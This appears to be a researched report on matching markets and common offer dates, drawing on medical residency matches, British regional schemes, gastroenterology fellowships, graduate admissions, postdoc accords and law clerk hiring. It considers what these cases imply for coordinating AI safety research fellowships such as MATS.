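The theorems about deferred acceptance apply once everyone has submitted a list, so they don't show whether people will wait for the match when a competitor may be hiring early. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, where countries, regions and specialties have tried matches of different designs, and several of those matches have collapsed.

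### American residencies before and after 1952

From about 1900, American hospitals hired new doctors earlier and earlier. By 1944, according to Roth and Xing, medical students were arranging their first hospital posts two years before they graduated. In 1945 the medical schools began to withhold information about students until an agreed date. Hiring then moved later, first to the third year of medical school and then to the fourth.

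Hospitals then ran into congestion. Under the 1945 rules, an offer stayed open for ten days. A student with an offer from a second-choice hospital had reason to wait until the tenth day, and by then the hospital's next candidates might have committed elsewhere. Hospitals could not make extra offers as a safeguard because, as Niederle and Roth point out, accreditation rules generally stop a programme from offering more places than its quota. The time allowed for replies shrank quickly. In 1949 the participants rejected even twelve hours as too long and set no minimum. Some people made hasty agreements and later broke them.

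In 1952 the market adopted a voluntary central match. Its procedure was equivalent to the deferred acceptance algorithm that Gale and Shapley published a decade later. The match is still in use, with changes, and is run by the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). In the 2026 match, 48,050 applicants submitted ranked lists for 44,344 positions (NRMP, 2026).

Medical schools ended the practice of hiring two years early by setting a common date, before the match began. The match relieved the congestion that followed, which is probably why hiring has not moved earlier again.

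### The redesign of the 1990s

In the mid-1990s many medical students came to believe that the match favoured hospitals and that applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences. Student groups and the advocacy group Public Citizen called for a different algorithm, and in 1995 the NRMP's board commissioned one. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999) describes how Roth and Peranson built and tested it.

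By then the match had to handle requirements that linked applicants or posts to one another. Couples wanted two posts near each other, and some applicants needed a first-year post to go with a second-year one. Some programmes passed their unfilled places to other programmes, and some wanted an even number of residents. With such requirements, a stable matching may not exist.

The new algorithm adds applicants one at a time, and each applies to programs in order of preference. If a newcomer displaces someone, that person applies to their next choice. If the displaced person is half of a couple, their partner may have to give up a place too, which leaves an opening that somebody already placed might prefer. The algorithm looks for and resolves these cases before it adds the next applicant. This process is not guaranteed to produce a stable matching, but it did so on the real lists that Roth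 and Peranson tried. In 2026, 1,258 couples took part and 93.0% matched (NRMP, 2026).

Roth and Peranson ran the old and new algorithms on the lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Switching to the new algorithm changed the result for only about one applicant in a thousand, or some 20 people a year, and most of them did better. The NRMP adopted the new algorithm in 1997 and first used it in March 1998.

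The change was so small because which side proposes affects the outcome only when a market has more than one stable matching. Suppose applicant a prefers hospital X and applicant b prefers hospital Y, while X prefers b and Y prefers a. Giving both applicants their first choice is stable, and so is giving both hospitals theirs. But if a never had an interview at Y, Y will not rank a, and the only stable matching places a at X and b at Y.

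An applicant has time to interview at only a small fraction of programmes. Roth and Peranson found that if the number of interviews per applicant stays small as the market grows, multiple stable matchings become rare, even when people's preferences are unrelated, and so do opportunities to gain by misreporting. The NRMP could therefore tell applicants to rank programmes in their true order of preference, and the advice would be right for nearly all of them.

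The lists at MATS are short too, so whether applicants or mentors propose would probably make little difference there either.

### British regions as a natural experiment

The American match shows that a stable procedure can last, but it does not show that the procedure lasted because it was stable. The British evidence is more useful for testing this explanation because different regions used different procedures at about the same time.

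British medical graduates had to spend a year in hospital posts before they could practise fully. Each region of the National Health Service ran its own market, with about 200 posts on average. By the mid-1960s students were arranging these posts well over a year before graduation. A Royal Commission recommended that each region set up a compulsory match like the American one. Nobody thought the details of the algorithm mattered, so the regions designed their own.

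Roth studied these schemes in 1991, and Roth and Xing summarise what happened to them. "Survived" means the scheme was still in use when Roth and Xing wrote in the early 1990s.

| Scheme | Stable procedure? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, from 1969 | Yes | Survived |
| Cardiff | Yes | Survived |
| Edinburgh, 1967–69 | No | Abandoned |
| Birmingham | No | Abandoned |
| Newcastle | No | Abandoned |
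| Sheffield | No | Abandoned |
| Cambridge | No | Survived |
| London Hospital | No | Survived |

Newcastle's procedure shows how instability led people to make early deals. It multiplied the rank a student gave a post by the rank the post's consultant gave the student, then matched the pairs with the lowest products first. Suppose a student, Lena, and a consultant, Ruth, rank each other second, which gives a product of 4. Lena ranks another consultant, Sam, third, and he ranks her first, which gives 3. If Lena's first choice is already taken, the procedure matches her with Sam before it considers Ruth. If Ruth's other favourites are also taken, she may end up with her fifth choice. She and Lena are then a blocking pair, because they prefer each other to their matches.

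Lena and Ruth could have avoided this by agreeing over the telephone to rank each other first. Their product would then have been 1, and the procedure would have matched them at once. Many people made such arrangements. By the time the regions abandoned these schemes, participants had agreed up to 80% of posts in advance and submitted lists with a single name, so anyone who took part honestly was competing for the remaining posts.

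Eight schemes are a small sample. If stability did not affect survival, and four of the eight survived by chance, both stable schemes would be among the survivors about one time in five. The evidence is stronger than this figure suggests, because the single-name lists show how the failures happened and because Edinburgh tried both kinds of procedure. It used an unstable one for two years, then replaced it with a stable one, which it kept.

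The two schemes that survived without guaranteeing stable matches, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, used linear programming, a standard way to find the assignment with the highest total score. Their markets were the smallest, with about 100 posts each. Roth suggested that continuing relationships between students and consultants there discouraged private deals, and that the procedure was harder to use to formalise such deals. AI safety fellowships may resemble these two schemes more than Birmingham's, as many of the mentors know one another. A single programme could perhaps use an imperfect procedure for years before early deals destroyed it, if they ever did.

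### A laboratory test of two procedures

The British regions differed in more than their algorithms, so Kagel and Roth ran a laboratory experiment in which only the algorithm differed (*The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, 2000). Participants played firms and workers in a market with three periods. A match in the last period paid each partner between $4 and $16, depending on whom they matched with. Matching one period early cost $1, two periods early cost $2, and anyone who never matched earned nothing.

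Firms could make few offers in the time available, so waiting was risky. Someone who could secure a partner worth $15 in the earliest period would earn $13 after the $2 cost of matching then. Waiting would earn less on average if the chance of ending up with a partner worth $5 instead was more than 20%. Participants learned to match early, as hospitals and students had.

After ten such markets, Kagel and Roth introduced a central match in the last period for anyone who had not yet matched. Some groups used Edinburgh's stable procedure and others used Newcastle's. Participants could still make deals in the earlier periods, as before. Early matching declined under Edinburgh's procedure but not under Newcastle's.

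This is good evidence that the algorithm itself can make the difference, because the groups faced the same payoffs and costs of matching early. It is weaker evidence about how large the difference would be elsewhere, because the laboratory markets were small and the participants had no reputations to protect and did not have to decide whether to set up a match.

### How gastroenterology lost its match and restored it

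The central match for American gastroenterology fellowships collapsed in the 1990s even though its procedure was stable. Doctors enter these fellowships after a residency in internal medicine. The match began in 1986 and was held about a year before the fellowships started.

McKinney, Niederle and Roth traced the failure of the gastroenterology fellowship match in *The Collapse of a Medical Labor Clearinghouse* (2005). In the mid-1990s the specialty's leaders believed the country was training too many gastroenterologists. They announced a plan to cut fellowship places by a quarter to a half over five years, and training also became a year longer. In 1996 the number of places fell as planned, but the number of applicants fell much further, leaving fewer applicants than places for the first time.

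Programmes could see that they were receiving fewer applications, and some made early offers to avoid being left with empty places. Applicants had heard mainly about the cuts, so many thought places were scarce and accepted, although applicants were the ones in short supply and could have waited safely. As these applicants left the match, it became less useful to those who remained. Programmes offered roughly 300 places through it in 1996 and fewer than 20 in 1999, after which the specialty abandoned it.

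Niederle, Roth and Ünver's theory implies that a shortage of workers should not cause early hiring, because workers in short supply will refuse early offers. The early hiring in gastroenterology is consistent with this theory if applicants did not know about the shortage. This suggests that publishing the numbers of applicants and places as soon as they are known would be an inexpensive precaution for any match.

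After the match collapsed, exploding offers spread and hiring moved to almost two years before the fellowship began. A residency in internal medicine lasts three years, so programmes were choosing people who had completed only about one. Offers also came at different times, and applicants could not easily compare programmes in different cities. Niederle and Roth compared where gastroenterologists had done their residencies and fellowships before, during and after the match. They found that programmes recruited more from their own hospitals and regions when there was no match.

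This loss of mobility harms doctors whose best programme is far away, but the extent of the harm is hard to judge. Some doctors who stayed may have wanted to stay, and nobody measured whether local hiring produced worse gastroenterologists.

By 2005 many programme directors wanted the match back, but they feared that competitors would hire the best candidates before it took place. Deborah Proctor, the gastroenterologist who led the effort, was answering three or four emails a day on this subject. In a June 2005 email to Niederle and Roth, she summed up the directors' attitude as "I want to make sure MY competition is in the match".

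The specialty's four major organisations could not stop directors from making exploding offers, so they all adopted a resolution allowing applicants who had accepted an early offer to resign from it and enter the match. Directors then had little to gain from making early offers, because accepting one no longer took an applicant off the market.

The restored gastroenterology match took place on 21 June 2006, for fellowships starting in 2007. Of 154 eligible programmes, 121 (79%) took part, and the match filled 98% of the places they offered. Participation rose the following year. For 2026, programmes offered 759 places and filled 755, according to *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match* (Becker's ASC).

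| Period | Hiring method | Time before the fellowship starts | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 to mid-1990s | Match | About one year | Fell sharply after 1996 |
| After the collapse | Exploding offers at scattered dates | Up to almost two years | No match |
| 2006 | Restored match | About one year | 121 of 154 programmes |
| 2026 | Match | About seven months | 759 places offered |

The last interval comes from the newest round, which covers gastroenterology and other specialties. Its results came out on 2 December 2026, for fellowships beginning in July 2027. Hiring now happens later than it did under the original match.

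The specialty introduced the match and the resolution together, after a long campaign, so we can't tell from its history how much each contributed to the recovery. Other evidence suggests that both mattered. In the 1940s, hospitals tried open offers without a match and ran into congestion. In the 1990s, gastroenterologists had a stable match but no protection against early offers, and the match collapsed. In Niederle and Roth's laboratory markets, hiring moved later once applicants could renege, which also supports the view that the resolution helped.

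### Where the parallel with research fellowships fails

Gastroenterology fellowships are the closest medical parallel to research fellowships. The field is small and specialised, newcomers learn by working under senior people, and the average programme has only about three places a year. But the two kinds of fellowship differ in ways that affect how much a match could achieve.

The largest difference is in how early hiring takes place, which is the problem the gastroenterology match solved. Gastroenterologists were hiring almost two years ahead, while MATS plans to make its winter 2027 offers nine to eleven weeks ahead, so AI safety programmes can't gain much from moving offers later. They might gain from making their offers at the same time, but the gastroenterology figures mainly measure how early hiring took place, so they are weak evidence of how large that gain would be.

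Gastroenterology fellowships all start in July, and a doctor normally takes only one. AI safety programmes start throughout the year and last from nine weeks to several months, and a person can do two in a row. An annual match would make some applicants wait for months. A quarterly match would include fewer programmes each time, which would reduce the benefit of a thick market.

Applicants face much more competition for MATS than for gastroenterology fellowships. Becker's ASC reports that 38.5% of applicants who preferred gastroenterology did not match, which implies about 1.6 applicants for each place. MATS had about 17.5 applicants per offer in summer 2026. Most of the work of selection at MATS is deciding which applicants to consider at all, and a match does not help with that.

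Medical applicants have passed the same licensing examinations and completed similar residencies, so a programme can judge most of them from a file and an interview. Applicants to an AI safety fellowship may be undergraduates, physicists or software engineers with ten years' experience, and a mentor may need a trial task to tell whether one of them suits a project. The rankings that mentors submit to a match would therefore probably contain more errors than those of medical programmes.

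Gastroenterology's resolution would also be harder to copy in AI safety. Gastroenterology had four professional organisations that nearly every director recognised, and accredited programmes that could not easily leave the field. A new AI safety researcher who gave up a place might be following the rules and still lose a valuable reference.

### Does a match hold down pay?

Residents work long hours for modest salaries, and critics, including Priest and Posner, have blamed the match. *Matching and Price Competition* (Bulow and Levin, 2006) offers a theory of how the match could cause this. In its model, each hospital announces one salary before it knows which doctor it will get, and a stable match then assigns the doctors.

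Suppose a famous hospital and an ordinary one each want to hire one of two doctors, who will both go wherever the pay is higher. The stronger doctor is worth $20,000 a year more than the weaker one to the famous hospital, and $10,000 more to the ordinary hospital. If the hospitals could make each doctor a separate offer, the famous hospital would have to pay the stronger doctor $10,000 above the basic salary to outbid the ordinary hospital.

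When two hospitals must each post a single salary, bidding high is risky because a hospital pays that salary even if it gets the weaker doctor. Both therefore bid less. If either hospital's salary were predictable, the other could outbid it by a dollar, so in equilibrium each picks its salary at random from a range.

| | Bids for individual doctors | One posted salary, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger doctor's pay above the basic salary | $10,000 | $5,800 |
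| Weaker doctor's pay above the basic salary | $0 | $1,700 |
| Total | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| Chance that the famous hospital gets the stronger doctor | 100% | 75% |

Total pay falls by a quarter and becomes more equal, and the weaker doctor gains. Bulow and Levin found that in larger markets, too, pay is lower and less spread out than under competitive bidding. They also found that little efficiency is lost, because the hospitals that value good doctors most still usually get them.

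In this model, pay falls mostly because each hospital posts a single salary, not because of the matching algorithm. Hospitals would have the same reason to bid cautiously if they posted salaries and then hired by telephone instead of through a match. Fellowships already announce one stipend for everyone, so joining a match would not introduce this effect. It could still do harm if programmes that now negotiate with individuals had to stop.

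In a 2003 study of medical fellowships, Niederle and Roth compared pay in internal medicine specialties that hired through a match with pay in those that did not, and found no significant difference. Pay in gastroenterology also seems not to have changed when that specialty's match collapsed.

These comparisons rule out a large effect on pay within one specialty, but they could miss an effect across specialties. Many hospitals pay trainees by year of training, regardless of specialty. A gastroenterology fellow would earn about as much as a cardiology fellow at the same hospital, even if only one of the specialties used a match. If the much larger residency match held down the whole pay scale, comparing fellowships would not reveal it.

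In *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015), Agarwal used data on who matched where in family medicine to estimate how much residents value different programmes, then simulated a market in which salaries could adjust freely. He estimated that even in this market, residents would on average earn at least $23,000 a year less than their work was worth to the hospital.

Hospitals with better training can pay residents less because that training is valuable and places are limited. Suppose a resident's work is worth $80,000 at either of two hospitals, and training at the better one is worth an extra $20,000 to the resident. If the other hospital pays $80,000, the better one can pay $60,000 and be equally attractive. The $20,000 difference is in effect tuition. If the better hospital could expand freely, it would hire more residents until this advantage disappeared, but its number of places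 is fixed. Agarwal therefore concluded that the limit on places, not the match, was the likely cause of low salaries.

His estimate covers one specialty and depends on assumptions, including that programmes broadly agree on which residents are best. It also takes the number of places as given. If the profession keeps that number down, residents may still have a complaint, but changing the matching procedure would not resolve it. Together, the estimate and the fellowship comparisons make it unlikely that the match accounts for most of the gap between residents' pay and the value of their work, though it may have a smaller effect of the kind Bulow and Levin describe.

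### What a match leaves unfilled

A match can assign only the applicants who enter it, and the results for 2026 vary widely between specialties. The table gives the share of places that the algorithm filled. The total for all fellowships comes from the NRMP (2026), and the figures for infectious diseases come from *ID fellowship fill rates rise in 2026 Match* (Pfeiffer, 2026).

| Match | Places | Filled |
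|---|---|---|
| All residencies, 2026 | 44,344 | 93.5% |
| Family medicine residencies, 2026 | 5,491 | 83.6% |
| All fellowships starting in 2026 | 15,358 | 84.4% |
| Gastroenterology fellowships starting in 2026 | 759 | 99.5% |
| Adult infectious disease fellowships starting in 2027 | 450 | 66.7% |
| Paediatric infectious disease fellowships starting in 2027 | 82 | 58.5% |

Gastroenterology and adult infectious diseases use the same algorithm in the same match, but gastroenterology filled nearly all its places while infectious diseases filled two-thirds, because far more doctors want to be gastroenterologists. The infectious disease figure rose from 60.9% the year before, and NRMP's *Fellowship Fill Rate and Applicant Participation Rise* (2026) reported increases across the match as a whole. A clearinghouse is unlikely to help much if a research programme struggles to attract applicants.

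Unpopularity is only one reason places go unfilled. The 2026 residency match left 2,862 positions unfilled and at least 6,500 applicants without one. Some programmes had presumably rejected all the remaining applicants, but others had never interviewed them. Suppose a little-known programme interviews five people for one place, and all five go to programmes they like better. The place stays empty, even if a sixth applicant whom the programme never interviewed would gladly have taken it.

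The NRMP handles these cases in a supplementary round during the same week, when unmatched applicants can apply for positions that are still open. Programmes put 2,581 positions into that round in 2026. The NRMP (2026) reports an overall fill rate of 99% for the year, which presumably includes positions filled in the supplementary round. Research fellowship programmes could run a similar round without a central match by sharing a list of open places.

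### Why applications and interviews stay outside the match

NRMP's *Results and Data* (2026) describes the organisation as neither an application service nor an interview service. Applicants apply through other bodies, programmes decide whom to interview, and both sides then send ranked lists to the NRMP. The algorithm has to come last because it uses these rankings, and applicants and programmes can't rank each other well until they have met.

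A match therefore removes congestion in making offers but not in reading applications. It may even increase the number of interviews. When offers come early, applicants can stop interviewing once they accept one. In a match, nobody receives an offer before the results come out, so nervous applicants keep adding interviews as insurance until rank lists are due. The long rise in residency interviews and the spread of preference signals both took place in specialties that already had a stable match.

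Interviews also determine much of the result before the algorithm runs, because few stable matchings remain once programmes have chosen whom to interview.

Research fellowships would face the same limit. At MATS, a clearinghouse could start only after the streams had submitted their rankings. By then, applicants would already have written their applications, and mentors would have read them and interviewed candidates.

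## Evidence from common offer dates in academic hiring and law clerkships

A common date is much easier to set up than a match, because employers still make their own offers and agree only on a calendar. Roth and Xing describe three dates the calendar may set: the first day for interviews, the first day for offers, and the first day on which an employer may require an answer. American doctoral programmes and several groups of postdoctoral employers have focused on the answer date. Federal judges hiring law clerks have mostly tried to control the dates of interviews and offers, and their agreements have repeatedly broken down.

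### The 15 April resolution

Doctoral admission is the closest of these markets to choosing a research mentor. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, has tried since the mid-1960s to set norms for recruiting graduate students. According to Niederle and Roth, over 350 American universities subscribe to its resolution, which says that students need not answer an offer of financial support before 15 April. A programme that sets an earlier deadline violates the intent of the resolution.

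Under the wording that Niederle and Roth describe, students pressed to answer several offers early could also "accept each one and then, by April 15, resign from all but one". Students can do this without anyone's cooperation, whereas a ban on early deadlines works only if programmes obey it.

In the earlier example, Sam's offer was worth 60 to Lena, and she had some chance of an offer from Ruth worth 100. Suppose that chance is 40%. If accepting Sam's offer binds her, the offer is worth 60. If she can accept and later resign, it is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, the same as an open offer. If resigning would hurt her reputation by an amount she values at 15, Sam's offer is worth 0.4 × (100 − 15) + 0.6 × 60 = 70. If the damage exceeded 40, she would never resign, and the right to resign would be worthless. Hundreds of universities reduce that damage by agreeing that resigning before 15 April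 is acceptable.

The Council of Graduate Schools' *Resolution Regarding Graduate Scholars, Fellows, Trainees and Assistants* (2018) required a student who had already accepted one offer to get a written release from that programme before accepting another after 15 April. The council dropped this requirement from autumn 2020, and since then students have only had to tell the programme that they are withdrawing.

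The council loosened the wording again in 2026. A student who changes their mind before 15 April is now encouraged to notify the programme as a courtesy, and must give written notice only after that date. Karnes (2026), in *New April 15 Resolution for Fall 2027 Admissions*, explains that the council made the changes after members raised new questions about admissions. The changes apply to offers for autumn 2027 onwards, and universities that signed the old version before 10 April 2026 have to sign again.

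Programmes could count on their students after 15 April because leaving then required a release. Without that requirement, a rival can recruit a student in May, and the first programme gets only a letter saying the student is leaving. This is better for the student but leaves the programme less sure how many students it will have.

The Council of Graduate Schools does not police the resolution itself. Its *April 15 Resolution FAQ* describes a complaints process instead. An applicant who faces an early deadline shows the offer letter to a competing programme, which passes it to its own graduate dean. That dean contacts the graduate dean at the university that made the offer, who should then correct the department. The complaint goes no further if that university never signed the resolution. The resolution also does not cover offers without financial support, courses that start in winter, spring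 or summer, or many business and medical schools.

Nobody seems to have counted breaches of the April 15 resolution. The University of Utah's *Navigating the April 15th Deadline*, a guide by the mathematician Tom Alberts, describes them as occasional and attributes most of them to departments that don't know their university has signed. Alberts recommends responding with a polite email that links to the resolution. One mathematician's experience can't establish a national rate, but if departments break the rule mainly out of ignorance, it is working fairly well.

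### What waiting until April costs

An applicant with a February offer has little reason to answer it before April. Alberts describes the effect on the Utah mathematics department. In late January or early February, it sends out two and a half to three times as many offers as it has places. From mid-February to mid-March, hardly anyone replies, and the waiting list barely moves. The decisions then arrive in a rush, and the department sometimes makes new offers less than a week before the deadline.

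The resolution sets a date but no minimum time to decide, so an applicant who receives an offer in early February has over two months, while one who comes off the waiting list on 10 April may have five days. The economists' association avoided this problem in its 2023–24 guidance by asking for both a common date and at least two weeks to decide.

A department that makes more offers than it has places can fill them without a long chain of refusals, but it needs room for extra students if too many accept. *USC revokes some Ph.D. acceptances citing fund issues* (Daily Trojan, 2025) describes a classics department in Los Angeles that had three places and usually made six offers, expecting half to be accepted. If each applicant independently had a 50% chance of accepting, more than three would accept about a third of the time. In most years the university tolerated the excess.

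A mentor with one place can't safely make extra offers. Two offers, each with a 50% chance of acceptance, would leave the mentor with no fellow a quarter of the time and two fellows another quarter. A programme with 100 places could make 200 such offers and usually finish within 14 of its target, but it would have to persuade mentors to take the fellows who accepted.

Programmes can recover some places sooner by asking applicants whether they have decided. Under the council's 2026 guidance, a programme may, with its dean's approval, set intermediate dates by which applicants must accept, decline or ask for more time. It must grant any request for time up to 15 April, but it may withdraw an offer from someone who doesn't reply. This frees places held by people who have chosen another programme but not said so. It doesn't free places held by people who are still undecided, who were the ones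 blocking the psychologists' telephone market. Alberts asks applicants to help by holding no more than two offers, since anyone with three can usually tell which they like least.

### When universities withdrew open offers

In spring 2025, American universities feared large cuts in federal research funding and became much less willing to take extra students, while more applicants accepted their offers. According to Physics Today's *Funding uncertainties muddle graduate admissions* (2025), the physics department at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign cut its offers by about a third, hoping for 45 to 50 new students, but 78 applicants accepted. The previous class had 75 students, so the share of applicants who accepted must have risen by roughly half.

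Some universities responded by withdrawing offers that applicants were still entitled to consider. The Daily Northwestern's *Northwestern directs some graduate programs to cap class sizes, defer enrollments* (2025) reports that in late March officials told programmes near their targets to defer their remaining offers within hours. Northwestern let everyone who had accepted start that autumn. Chemists at the University of Oregon also withdrew unanswered offers, and Little Village's *Iowa State University rescinds some admission offers for graduate students* reports that some Iowa State departments did the same. The classics department with three places had received four acceptances before it withdrew its other offers, and it honoured all four.

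AAMC's *How uncertainty around cuts to scientific research is impacting the future biomedical research workforce* describes an applicant, Mathew Sarti, who had confirmed with one university that his offer was good until 15 April. At the end of March, the university deferred his place for a year. Another applicant, Isaac Lock, committed to a programme as soon as it accepted him because he feared losing the offer.

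Lock's reaction made sense, but it made the problem worse, because each early acceptance brought some programme closer to its limit and gave it a reason to withdraw other offers. The Northwestern professor the newspaper interviewed thought offers withdrawn elsewhere had brought in "many very early acceptances", and a department at Los Angeles reported the same. This pattern resembled a bank run, to which Echenique and Pereyra compared early hiring.

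The resolution gave these applicants little protection. Once a student accepts an offer, both sides should honour the agreement, but the wording then in force did not expressly stop a university from withdrawing an unaccepted offer. The 2026 version adds a general commitment to give students time to receive and consider offers, but still does not expressly ban withdrawal. An open offer that the employer may cancel at any moment is in some ways worse than an exploding one, because the applicant doesn't know the deadline. The rules allowed students to protect themselves by accepting at once and resigning later, but if many did so, programmes could no longer tell from their acceptances how many students were coming.

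### Postdoctoral offers in mathematics and astronomy

Mathematics departments coordinate their deadlines for postdoctoral offers with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which awards postdoctoral fellowships. Candidates used to face department deadlines before they knew whether they had won a fellowship. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Departments Again Coordinate Postdoctoral Job Offer Deadlines*, more than 150 departments agreed not to require answers before 5 February 2024 for jobs starting that autumn. The NSF agreed to notify all its applicants by 26 January, which left candidates ten days to compare their options.

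The agreement excludes tenure-track jobs and covers only candidates who finished their doctorate within the previous two years. The society publishes the list of departments, so a candidate with an earlier deadline can see whether the department has broken a promise. The list is evidence of wide support, but it doesn't show how many departments kept to the date.

Astronomers have had a common answer date for longer. The American Astronomical Society adopted its policy in 1988 and reaffirmed it in 2003 and 2006, according to the *High-Energy Theory Postdoc Deadline Accord* (2023), a website where particle theorists organised their own agreement. Astronomy groups make most of their offers in January and don't require answers before 15 February. The particle theorists cited this as proof that a mid-February date could work, so they may have been inclined to view astronomy's record favourably.

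### Particle theory's three dates

Theoretical particle physicists agreed in 2007 not to require answers to postdoctoral offers before 7 January. That date came just after the winter holidays, when it was hard for candidates to reach their mentors and for departments to meet. *The Postdoc Accord in Theoretical High Energy Physics* (2023) reports a 2023 survey in which 588 people gave their views on alternatives. They liked 7 January least and 15 February most.

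The organisers then had to move a whole field to a new date. A group that moved alone would have held its offers open five weeks longer than its rivals. The organisers therefore wrote an accord that would bind nobody until at least 65 of the existing signatories (about 70%) and at least 100 groups in total had signed, so a group could sign without risking being one of only a few to change dates. If the accord missed either threshold on 30 September 2023, it would be postponed for a year, and if it still fell short the following June, it would lapse. By the September deadline, 181 groups had signed, including 85% of those in the old agreement.

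Particle theorists also have unusually good information about what employers do. The HEP Theory Postdoc Rumor Mill (2025), a public website, lists offers, acceptances and refusals by institution. Volunteers submit the reports and nobody guarantees their accuracy, but a group that pressed candidates for early answers would risk many colleagues hearing about it.

Data from this website cover the last six seasons under the January date. Candidates had accepted 90% of the year's offers within two weeks of the deadline and 95% within three. Those who received an offer before 1 January accepted their preferred offer an average of 12 days after getting it. Groups could apparently make their second and third offers quickly once the date had passed. The figures may make the system look better than it is, since people who get late offers may not bother to report them. They also don't show whether people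 who accepted before Christmas did so freely or under pressure.

The 2024 season ended with the field using two deadlines. The following year, as CERN's *Postdoc Acceptance Deadline* announced, the laboratory's theory group used 15 January for formal theory, the more mathematical branch that includes string theory, and 15 February for everything else. A candidate who worked in both areas could have to answer a formal theory group a month before other groups' offers came due. The organisers' survey had found that formal theorists also preferred February, but the survey and all the signatures had not been enough to establish a single deadline.

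String theorists ran another survey at their 2024 conference. Strings 2024's *High-Energy Theory Postdoc Deadline Accord* (2024) reports responses from 498 applicants and from 214 employers at about 115 institutions. Employers were asked what prevented their institution from moving to 15 February, which suggests the obstacles were partly administrative. The American Physical Society had meanwhile appointed a panel to look for a single date. Its Division of Particles and Fields' *Postdoc Acceptance Deadline* (2025) describes a further survey, a public meeting in October 2024 and a final report in January 2025.

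The panel recommended 31 January, between the two dates in use. By November 2025 more than 150 groups had adopted it, according to the APS Division of Particles and Fields' *November 2025 DPF Newsletter* (2025). Since 31 January 2026 was a Saturday, the first season's deadline was 30 January.

Reaching this compromise took two years, several surveys and two rounds of signatures, even though the field already had a common date and its members wanted to keep one. The later dates also leave candidates less time to arrange a visa, childcare or a job for a partner before they start.

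Some European groups combine a common offer date with shared screening. AcademicJobsOnline's *Joint European Postdoc Application in Theoretical High Energy Physics* describes a scheme in which a candidate sends one application to many institutes, and a committee with members from all of them evaluates it. This reduces the work of applying, but there is no central match. Every institute has signed the accord, and each still makes its own offers, most of them no earlier than 16 January.

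### The economists' season and its late round

The job market for economists has a looser calendar. Candidates' preference signals reach employers in early December, interviews follow around the turn of the year, and the American Economic Association (AEA) recommends how long offers should stay open. Departments have not signed any agreement to follow this recommendation.

Until interviews moved online, the January meetings kept offers from drifting earlier, though that was not their purpose. The association is now trying to achieve the same effect by requesting a January date and two weeks' notice.

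The AEA also runs a late clearing round each spring, known as the scramble. Candidates still looking for a job and employers with a vacancy can register, and each side then sees a list of those registered on the other. The association doesn't rank or match anyone. Without such a list, an employer that loses its last candidate in March has to guess which of its earlier applicants are still available. Candidates may hesitate to register because doing so reveals that they have no job, but the stigma is probably smaller when many people are on the list.

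### Hiring dates for law clerks

A law clerk is usually a recent graduate who spends a year or two helping a judge with research and drafting. Clerkships with prominent federal judges are valuable, and judges compete for the same few students. Roth and Xing list federal clerkships as a market that tried uniform dates and then returned to uncontrolled early hiring.

In 2003, judges tried again with a plan to wait until the autumn of a student's third and final year before hiring. The plan lasted about ten years. In 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., announced that its judges would hire whenever they saw fit. The Washington judges would have preferred to keep the plan, but they thought it no longer worked because so many judges elsewhere were hiring early.

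A judge can defect from such a plan by interviewing a student before the date and making an offer on the spot. Niederle and Roth report that clerkship applicants often get exploding offers and almost never renege after accepting. A young lawyer who reneges on a federal judge may face professional consequences for years, so in Lena's example the cost of resigning would be far above 40. The early judge therefore keeps the student, and the judges who waited lose a candidate and have a strong reason to start earlier next time.

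The current plan began with students who entered law school in 2017 and delays applications until after the second year. Moreno (2020), in *Federal Law Clerk Hiring Plan Gets 2-Year Extension*, describes it as a set of voluntary guidelines that the courts were piloting until June 2022, after which judges could decide whether to continue. Judge Merrick Garland, a supporter, argued in Tipping the Scales' *Law Clerk Hiring Plan Gets Extension* that the plan lets judges see more applicants and evaluate them better.

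The plan was still running in 2026. *Federal Law Clerk Hiring Plan, 3rd and 4th Pilot Years* (OSCAR, 2020) gives the 2021 calendar, and *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch* (Lat, 2026) gives the 2026 calendar. OSCAR is the courts' online application system. All times are noon in Washington.

| Step | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges may receive applications | 14 June | 8 June |
| Judges may contact applicants | 15 June | 9 June |
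| Judges may interview and make offers | 15 June | 10 June |

The courts added the extra day before interviews as an experiment, because critics had complained of a mad scramble. One judge who follows the plan told Lat that it was "not exactly a humane process, but it's much less inhumane".

Under the plan, a judge who makes an offer must keep it open for at least 24 hours and let the applicant interview elsewhere in that time. This is still an exploding offer. An applicant who receives an offer at noon on Wednesday may have to answer on Thursday, even if she has an interview with a judge she prefers on Friday. The plan reduces the harm by having participating judges start at the same time, so an applicant can hope to hear from several of them within a day.

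The restrictions also cover only some applicants. OSCAR's *2025 Clerkship Hiring Season Underway!* (2025) explains that judges can see applications from final-year students and graduates immediately, so a judge who dislikes the June rush can hire one of them instead. Students who wait until June still accept jobs that start more than a year later. Lat mentions two judges on the plan who intended to share clerks for terms as late as 2029–30.

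Lat does not say how many judges follow the plan but describes them as mostly liberals or Democratic appointees. Participation is far from full, but hiring by large law firms has moved much further from a common timetable, and some firms now interview students in their first semester.

### Why some dates held

The table compares the rules and their records.

| Market | Common rule | Sponsor | Record |
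|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral programmes | No answer required before 15 April | Council of Graduate Schools, through graduate deans | In use since the 1960s; some universities withdrew open offers in 2025 |
| Mathematics postdocs | No answer required before 5 February (2024) | Departments, with the NSF | Wide support; compliance unknown |
| Astronomy postdocs | No answer required before 15 February | American Astronomical Society | Policy dates from 1988; compliance unknown |
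| Particle theory postdocs | No answer required before 7 January, later 31 January | Research groups | Lasted from 2007; split in 2024 and 2025 before a new common date |
| Economists | Offers open until 31 January, with at least two weeks to decide (2023–24 guidance) | AEA | Reports of early, short offers before the guidance; compliance unknown |
| Federal law clerks | No offers before a day in June, then 24 hours to decide | Federal courts | Earlier plans collapsed; some judges follow the present one |

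The agreements that lasted mainly regulate when an applicant must answer. If everyone can hold offers until 15 April, a programme gains little by making one in December, so it has no strong reason to break an agreed starting date for offers. The clerks' plan asks judges not to make early offers, even though these would still help them secure the clerks they want. An answer date also needs enforcement, since any employer could gain by setting a shorter deadline, but an applicant with a written offer can prove the breach.

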